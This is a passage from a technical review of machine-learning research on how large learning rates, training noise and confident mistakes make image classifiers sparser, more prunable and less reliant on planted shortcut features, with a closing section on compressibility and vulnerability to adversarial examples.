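Their simplest example has a single weight $\theta$. The network predicts $\theta^2 x$ for an input $x$, and the right answer is $x$, so the best weight is 1. If every input is 1 and the loss is $\tfrac14(1-\theta^2)^2$, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weight to

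$$\theta + \eta\,\theta\,(1-\theta^2).$$

Starting from 0.5 with $\eta = 0.5$, the weight goes to 0.69, 0.87 and 0.98 and settles at 1. With $\eta = 1.2$, it goes to 0.95, 1.06, 0.90, 1.10 and 0.81, and ends up alternating between about 0.73 and 1.14 because each step overshoots the minimum of the loss and lands on the other side. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that for a certain range of learning rates, the same bouncing happens when the inputs vary at random.

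Bouncing keeps the training noise going. Gradient descent on random examples behaves like gradient descent on the whole dataset with random errors added to the labels, and the variance of these errors is proportional to the loss. The noise would fade if the loss went to zero, but on the plateau the loss stays above zero, so the noise persists.

A slightly larger model shows why such noise favours sparsity. Its output is $\sum_i u_i v_i x_i$, so each input passes through two weights. The noise in $u_i$ is proportional to $v_i$ and vice versa, so if the two weights are about equal, each changes randomly in proportion to its own size. If each change multiplies a weight by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, the weight's expected value stays the same, but one change of each kind leaves 75% of the original weight, and ten of each leave less than 6%. Gradient descent rebuilds the weights needed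 to fit the data, while the others shrink towards zero.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on a problem with 200 inputs, only 20 of which affected the right answer, and 80 training examples. The longer they kept the learning rate high before lowering it, the sparser the solution and the lower the loss on new data. When they computed each gradient from all 80 examples at once, large steps still produced a plateau, but the solution was much less sparse and no better on new data. So the gains in sparsity and loss required the noise as well as large steps.

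For networks with ReLU neurons, they conjecture that the noise favours neurons that are active on few training examples. They trained DenseNets, a type of deep image classifier, without any penalty on the weights and measured the average share of a layer's activations that were nonzero and distinct, counting neurons with a correlation of at least 0.95 as one. Near the output, this share was typically 50% to 60% after training with small learning rates and 10% to 20% with larger ones. In a basic setup on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, test error fell from 60% to 35%.

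They add that it is not yet known whether sparsity causes the better generalisation. The measure also combines two effects, since the share falls both when more neurons are silent and when more duplicate each other. None of these datasets had a planted shortcut.

### Sparse in features of the input

Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024), in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, found that sparsity rises with the learning rate only up to a point. They made inputs with 16 features, each of which was enough to determine the label, and tested trained networks on inputs in which only one feature was informative. At low learning rates, the networks used all 16 features to a similar extent but none reliably. At moderately high rates, they relied on a few features much more than on the rest. At still higher rates, they became worse at using any feature. Sparsity peaked at rates just above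 the highest at which training could still converge, and these were also the best rates at which to start training.

"Sparse" here means relying on few properties of the input, which could be bad if one of them is a shortcut. In photographs, networks trained at moderately high learning rates favoured patterns of medium fineness over background colour, although some earlier work had assumed that large learning rates favour patterns that are easy to fit. Sadrtdinov and colleagues warn that spurious features could complicate these findings.

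### Experiments with planted shortcuts

Barsbey and colleagues used six datasets in which the core feature always gives the right label and a simpler spurious feature usually does.

| Dataset | Core feature | Spurious feature | Bias-conflicting training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Parity of a longer string | Parity of a shorter string | 10% |
| Moon-star | Shape of an object | Its position in the image | 10% |
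| Colored MNIST | Shape of a digit | Its colour | 2.5% |
| Double MNIST | Digit on the left | Brighter digit on the right | 2.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Photograph | Digit | 10% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Object in a photograph | Type of image corruption | 10% |

For fully connected networks, they raised the share to 25% in the last two datasets, which were otherwise too hard. They also used Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of face photographs in which hair colour and gender are correlated.

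The networks ranged from small fully connected ones to Wide ResNet-101-2, a large image classifier. In most experiments, each network trained at a constant learning rate, with no penalty on its weights, until it labelled every training example correctly. The main exception was a Swin Transformer, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. Barsbey and colleagues raised the learning rate until a run diverged or lost much of its accuracy, and averaged most results over at least three seeds.

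Besides prunability, they measured three properties of the last hidden layer. Activation compressibility is how well the largest 10% of the activations approximate the whole vector. Class separation compares the average distance between representations of the same class with the average distance between all representations:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average distance within a class}}{\text{average distance overall}} .$$

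It is close to 1 when each class forms a tight cluster. The third property is core-feature use, the average over neurons of

$$\rho\,\frac{\pi_{\text{top}} - \pi_{\text{rest}}}{\pi_{\text{top}} + \pi_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\pi_{\text{top}}$ is a neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, $\pi_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on the other classes, and $\rho$ is the share of images in the top class that activate it at all. A neuron with averages of 3 and 1 that fires on 80% of its top class scores 0.4. On an unbiased test set, a high score must come from the core feature, because the spurious one carries no information about the class.

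The main figures rescale every measure to the same height, so they show trends but not sizes. The table uses values from the appendix and gives the lowest and highest across the learning rates tried. These do not necessarily occur at the lowest and highest learning rates.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy, unbiased test set | Prunability | Activation compressibility | Class separation | Core-feature use |
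|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, fully connected | 55.3–85.7% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.33–0.68 | 0.01–0.14 | 0.03–0.15 |
| Colored MNIST, fully connected | 72.7–76.1% | 0.94–0.97 | 0.29–0.39 | 0.29–0.39 | 0.24–0.38 |
| Colored MNIST, ResNet-18 | 68.3–91.5% | 0.25–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 | 0.21–0.64 | 0.38–0.63 |
| Double MNIST, ResNet-50 | 42.0–95.7% | 0.23–0.50 | 0.16–0.26 | 0.17–0.68 | 0.15–0.39 |
| MNIST-CIFAR, ResNet-18 | 26.2–47.5% | 0.31–0.74 | 0.29–0.34 | 0.12–0.26 | 0.23–0.37 |
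| Corrupted CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 35.2–47.8% | 0.27–0.80 | 0.38–0.63 | 0.12–0.21 | 0.27–0.39 |
| CelebA, Swin Transformer | 40.9–48.2% (worst group) | 0.34–0.61 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.06–0.16 | 0.12–0.31 |

In the figures, all five measures generally rise with the learning rate. On Double MNIST, a ResNet-50's accuracy ranged from below 50% to nearly 100% depending only on the learning rate. Accuracy also tends to vary more with the learning rate in larger networks. On Colored MNIST, it varied by about 3 percentage points for a fully connected network, 23 for ResNet-18 and 31 for ResNet-50.

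These steady rises don't necessarily conflict with the peak that Sadrtdinov and colleagues found. Most of Barsbey and colleagues' networks had to fit all their training data at a constant learning rate, and the peak lies just above the rates where networks can do this. So their experiments probably stopped near the point where sparsity would have begun to fall.

### Other ways to train

A high learning rate is only one way to get these effects. Barsbey and colleagues varied one training setting at a time in ResNet-18. The table again gives the lowest and highest values.

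| Setting varied | Colored MNIST: accuracy | Prunability | MNIST-CIFAR: accuracy | Prunability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 72.3–92.2% | 0.26–0.80 | 24.3–47.5% | 0.29–0.69 |
| Batch size | 68.4–90.3% | 0.25–0.66 | 26.0–46.2% | 0.29–0.53 |
| Momentum | 68.4–91.2% | 0.26–0.75 | 25.9–46.4% | 0.29–0.67 |
| L1 penalty | 72.9–90.3% | 0.28–0.86 | 24.7–46.1% | 0.28–0.85 |
| L2 penalty | 71.7–89.7% | 0.26–0.76 | 24.2–47.1% | 0.29–0.62 |
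| Focal loss | 68.2–91.8% | 0.25–0.65 | 25.9–40.4% | 0.28–0.60 |
| Sharpness-aware training | 68.7–91.0% | 0.26–0.52 | 26.3–34.1% | 0.29–0.77 |

Momentum adds a share of the previous step to each new one. At the highest setting, 0.99, if the gradient keeps pointing the same way, each step eventually becomes 100 times as large as it would be without momentum. Smaller batches make each step noisier. Raising momentum or shrinking the batch is therefore partly another way to take larger or noisier steps, so it isn't surprising that both work almost as well as raising the learning rate.

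The L1 penalty adds a term to the loss proportional to the absolute size of each weight, and the L2 penalty adds one proportional to its square. Focal loss reduces the loss on examples the network already gets right. Sharpness-aware training is meant to find flat minima, and it does this by choosing each step to lower the loss at nearby weights where the loss is higher.

Large learning rates gave the highest accuracy on both datasets, though often by a small margin, while the L1 penalty gave the most prunable networks. On Colored MNIST, combining a large learning rate with an L2 penalty did better than either alone, with accuracies of 92.2% to 94.3% and prunability of 0.79 to 0.87.

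### Ordinary photographs

If ordinary photographs contain hidden shortcuts, the same effect might help to explain why high learning rates often improve accuracy on them. To look for this effect, Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ten seeds at a low and a high learning rate. They selected test images that more than 75% of the high-rate networks labelled correctly but fewer than 25% of the low-rate ones did. They estimated each pixel's contribution to the answer by adding up the output's sensitivity to that pixel as they gradually faded the image in from a blank one. The high-rate networks relied more on the outlines of objects, while the low-rate ones relied more on backgrounds, colours and textures.

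These images were selected because the networks trained with high learning rates classified them correctly, so they may exaggerate the difference. Barsbey and colleagues therefore also used a separate program to mark each image's background and computed the share of pixel contributions that fell in the background. This share fell as the learning rate rose, and a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet gave similar results.

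The evidence is weaker than for the planted shortcuts, because no unbiased test set exists for these photographs. A network that recognises objects better for any reason will probably depend more on the pixels that show them. Swapping the backgrounds and checking whether the answers change would be a more direct test.

### Confident mistakes

To explain how a higher learning rate could turn a network away from a shortcut, Barsbey and colleagues point to the period early in training when the network has learned the shortcut but not the core feature. At that stage, it labels most examples correctly but gets the bias-conflicting ones wrong. High learning rates make its weights and outputs grow quickly, so it becomes very confident, even when it is wrong.

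Suppose there are two classes and the network's score for the shortcut's label is always $m$ higher than its score for the other one. This difference is the margin. With cross-entropy, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ on an example where the shortcut is right and $\ln(1+e^{m})$ on one where it is wrong. If a share $r$ of the examples are bias-conflicting, they supply

$$\frac{r\ln(1+e^{m})}{r\ln(1+e^{m}) + (1-r)\ln(1+e^{-m})}$$

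of the total loss.

| Margin | Share of the loss with 10% bias-conflicting examples | With 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 65% | 30% |
| 5 | 99% | 95% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A confident network therefore trains almost entirely on the examples that contradict the shortcut, as if they were weighted more heavily. According to Barsbey and colleagues, the pressure to abandon the shortcut is weak at a low learning rate, so the network can keep it and memorise the exceptions.

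The same formula may explain why step size matters. If the network could change only the margin, the total loss would be lowest at $m = \ln\frac{1-r}{r}$, which is 2.2 for a share of 10%. Small steps would keep the margin near this value, where the gradients from the two kinds of example cancel. Large steps can overshoot it, as in the one-weight example, and produce the very confident mistakes. This is a simplification, because a real network also memorises examples and learns other features.

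Several observations fit the explanation. On the planted datasets, accuracy on unbiased data correlated very strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from bias-conflicting examples during training. In a network trained on Colored MNIST with a high learning rate, nearly all neurons that responded more to the digit than to its colour after about ten steps still did so at the end, but neurons that responded more to colour often changed. On CIFAR-10, using a high learning rate for only the first 1,000 steps gave most of the benefit.

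All this evidence is correlational, since the learning rate affects both the loss shares and the final accuracy. Focal loss tests the mechanism more directly, because it shifts training towards mistakes without changing the learning rate. It multiplies each example's loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the right label. With $\gamma = 2$, an example with $p = 0.9$ keeps 1% of its loss and one with $p = 0.1$ keeps 81%. Focal loss nearly matched the best accuracy from varying the learning rate on Colored MNIST but fell seven points short on MNIST-CIFAR, so reweighting may explain much of the learning rate's effect on the first dataset and less of it on the second.

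Barsbey and colleagues also offer a proof that confident mistakes mostly change the part of the network that computes the shortcut. The proof assumes that the network is a sum of separate parts and that the part for the core feature has already stopped changing on bias-conflicting examples. Those examples have no effect on the core part by assumption, and the proof doesn't show how the network learned the core feature.

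### When exceptions are too rare

The mechanism works only if some examples are exceptions to the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a case in which these exceptions become vanishingly rare. Each input is a string of $d$ numbers, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label depends on whether the first two numbers are equal (the core feature), but the third number (the shortcut) usually gives the label too. A network with one hidden layer learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. Once the network is confident about the examples where the shortcut works, their gradients become small, and it hardly learns the core feature.

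They prove that if the share of exceptions shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as the inputs get longer, the network ends up right on nearly all examples where the shortcut works and wrong on nearly all the others. This happens even when there is roughly enough data to learn the core feature if the shortcut were absent. The theorem requires the learning rate to shrink as well, so it doesn't show what large steps would do.

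LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that, when the share of exceptions stays constant, the network eventually learns the core feature but keeps the shortcut, in separate neurons. The smallest network that computes this core feature has four neurons, whereas the shortcut, $\max(0,x_3)-\max(0,-x_3)$, needs only two. A network that learned both would therefore need more neurons than one that relies only on the shortcut, so in this case the less compressible network would be the better one.

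### Is prunability a sign of robustness?

In Barsbey and colleagues' experiments, a high learning rate may have increased robustness and prunability in different ways. The noise from large steps could shrink neurons that the data don't require, while the confident mistakes could weaken the shortcut. If so, among networks trained at the same learning rate, the more prunable ones would be no more robust. One could test this by training many networks at one learning rate with different seeds, but the published averages over seeds don't show that variation.

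Activation sparsity is even less likely to cause robustness. The learning rates that raised prunability but not activation sparsity also raised accuracy on unbiased data. Barsbey and colleagues conclude that sparse activations are a later effect of large learning rates and do not produce prunability or robustness.

The prunability score also depends on the core feature because it uses accuracy on an unbiased test set. On Colored MNIST, the least prunable ResNet-18 had an average accuracy of about 17% to 23% after pruning. A pruned network that guesses at random would score 10% on this test, but so would one that still recognises every colour and can no longer recognise digits. On ordinary test data, the second network would score 97.5% and look highly prunable. A low score may therefore mean that pruning removed the core feature, not that the network was hard to compress.

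Measures that use no labels, such as activation compressibility, avoid this problem. Activation compressibility also rose with the learning rate, but it was often a poor guide to how much accuracy improved. For ResNet-18 on MNIST-CIFAR, accuracy ranged from 26.2% to 47.5%, while activation compressibility ranged only from 0.29 to 0.34.

Another difficulty is that the networks had to fit all their training data, so one that relied on colour in Colored MNIST also had to memorise up to 1,500 exceptions among 60,000 images. In MNIST-CIFAR, one that relied on the shortcut had to memorise 5,000 among 50,000. A network that used the core rule had no exceptions to memorise. A network with a shortcut and thousands of memorised exceptions could well be harder to compress than one with the core rule, even though the shortcut alone would be easier. If so, the relationship should weaken or reverse when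 the training data contain no exceptions. The experiments didn't test this, because at least 2.5% of the images in every planted dataset were exceptions.

### Raising one without the other

The link between prunability and robustness does not hold across different kinds of network. On Colored MNIST, fully connected networks were more prunable than ResNet-18 networks trained with a high learning rate and an L2 penalty, but relied more on colour. The fully connected networks had a prunability above 0.93 and an accuracy below 77% in every setting, while the ResNet-18 networks reached 94.3% accuracy with a prunability of at most 0.87.

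The link between robustness and compressibility does not always hold within one architecture, either. On MNIST-CIFAR, sharpness-aware training produced a prunability of 0.77, but its accuracy never exceeded 34.1%. Changing the learning rate produced an accuracy of 47.5%, with a prunability of at most 0.74. Barsbey and colleagues also report that averaging the weights of several networks can separate robustness from compressibility.

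*Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (2023) reports that sharpness-aware training lowers the rank of a network's features and improves its accuracy on new data. But forcing the features to have low rank directly did not improve accuracy on natural data, so low rank alone does not explain the improvement.

### Compressible networks and deliberate attacks

Compressibility can reduce another kind of robustness, which is robustness to adversarial examples. These are inputs that someone has changed slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a network give the wrong answer. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) shows that networks become more vulnerable to such changes when a few neurons or directions dominate their weights.

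Concentrating a layer's weights creates a few very sensitive directions. Suppose a layer stretches its input by different factors in 100 directions, and the squares of these factors add up to 100. If the factors are all equal, each is 1. If one direction accounts for nearly all of the sum of squares, its factor is almost 10, so an attacker who changes the input in that direction can have nearly ten times the effect. The other 99 directions hardly matter, which makes the layer compressible.

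They tested this by fine-tuning a Swin Transformer on photographs of house numbers with a penalty that concentrates the weights in fewer neurons. The strongest penalty reduced accuracy on ordinary images only from 88.9% to 87.5%, but reduced accuracy under adversarial attack from 38.4% to 8.3%. A mild penalty made little difference. Vulnerability also increased with compressibility in networks trained on adversarial examples, although this training made them more robust overall.

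The type of compressibility matters too. A penalty on individual weights partly offset the harm from concentrating weights in a few neurons, but it did not do so when the weights were concentrated in a few directions.

Raising the learning rate at first made small networks trained on handwritten digits more robust to attack, but this benefit quickly disappeared once higher rates began to concentrate the weights in fewer neurons. On data with planted shortcuts, by contrast, higher rates generally made networks both easier to prune and more robust.
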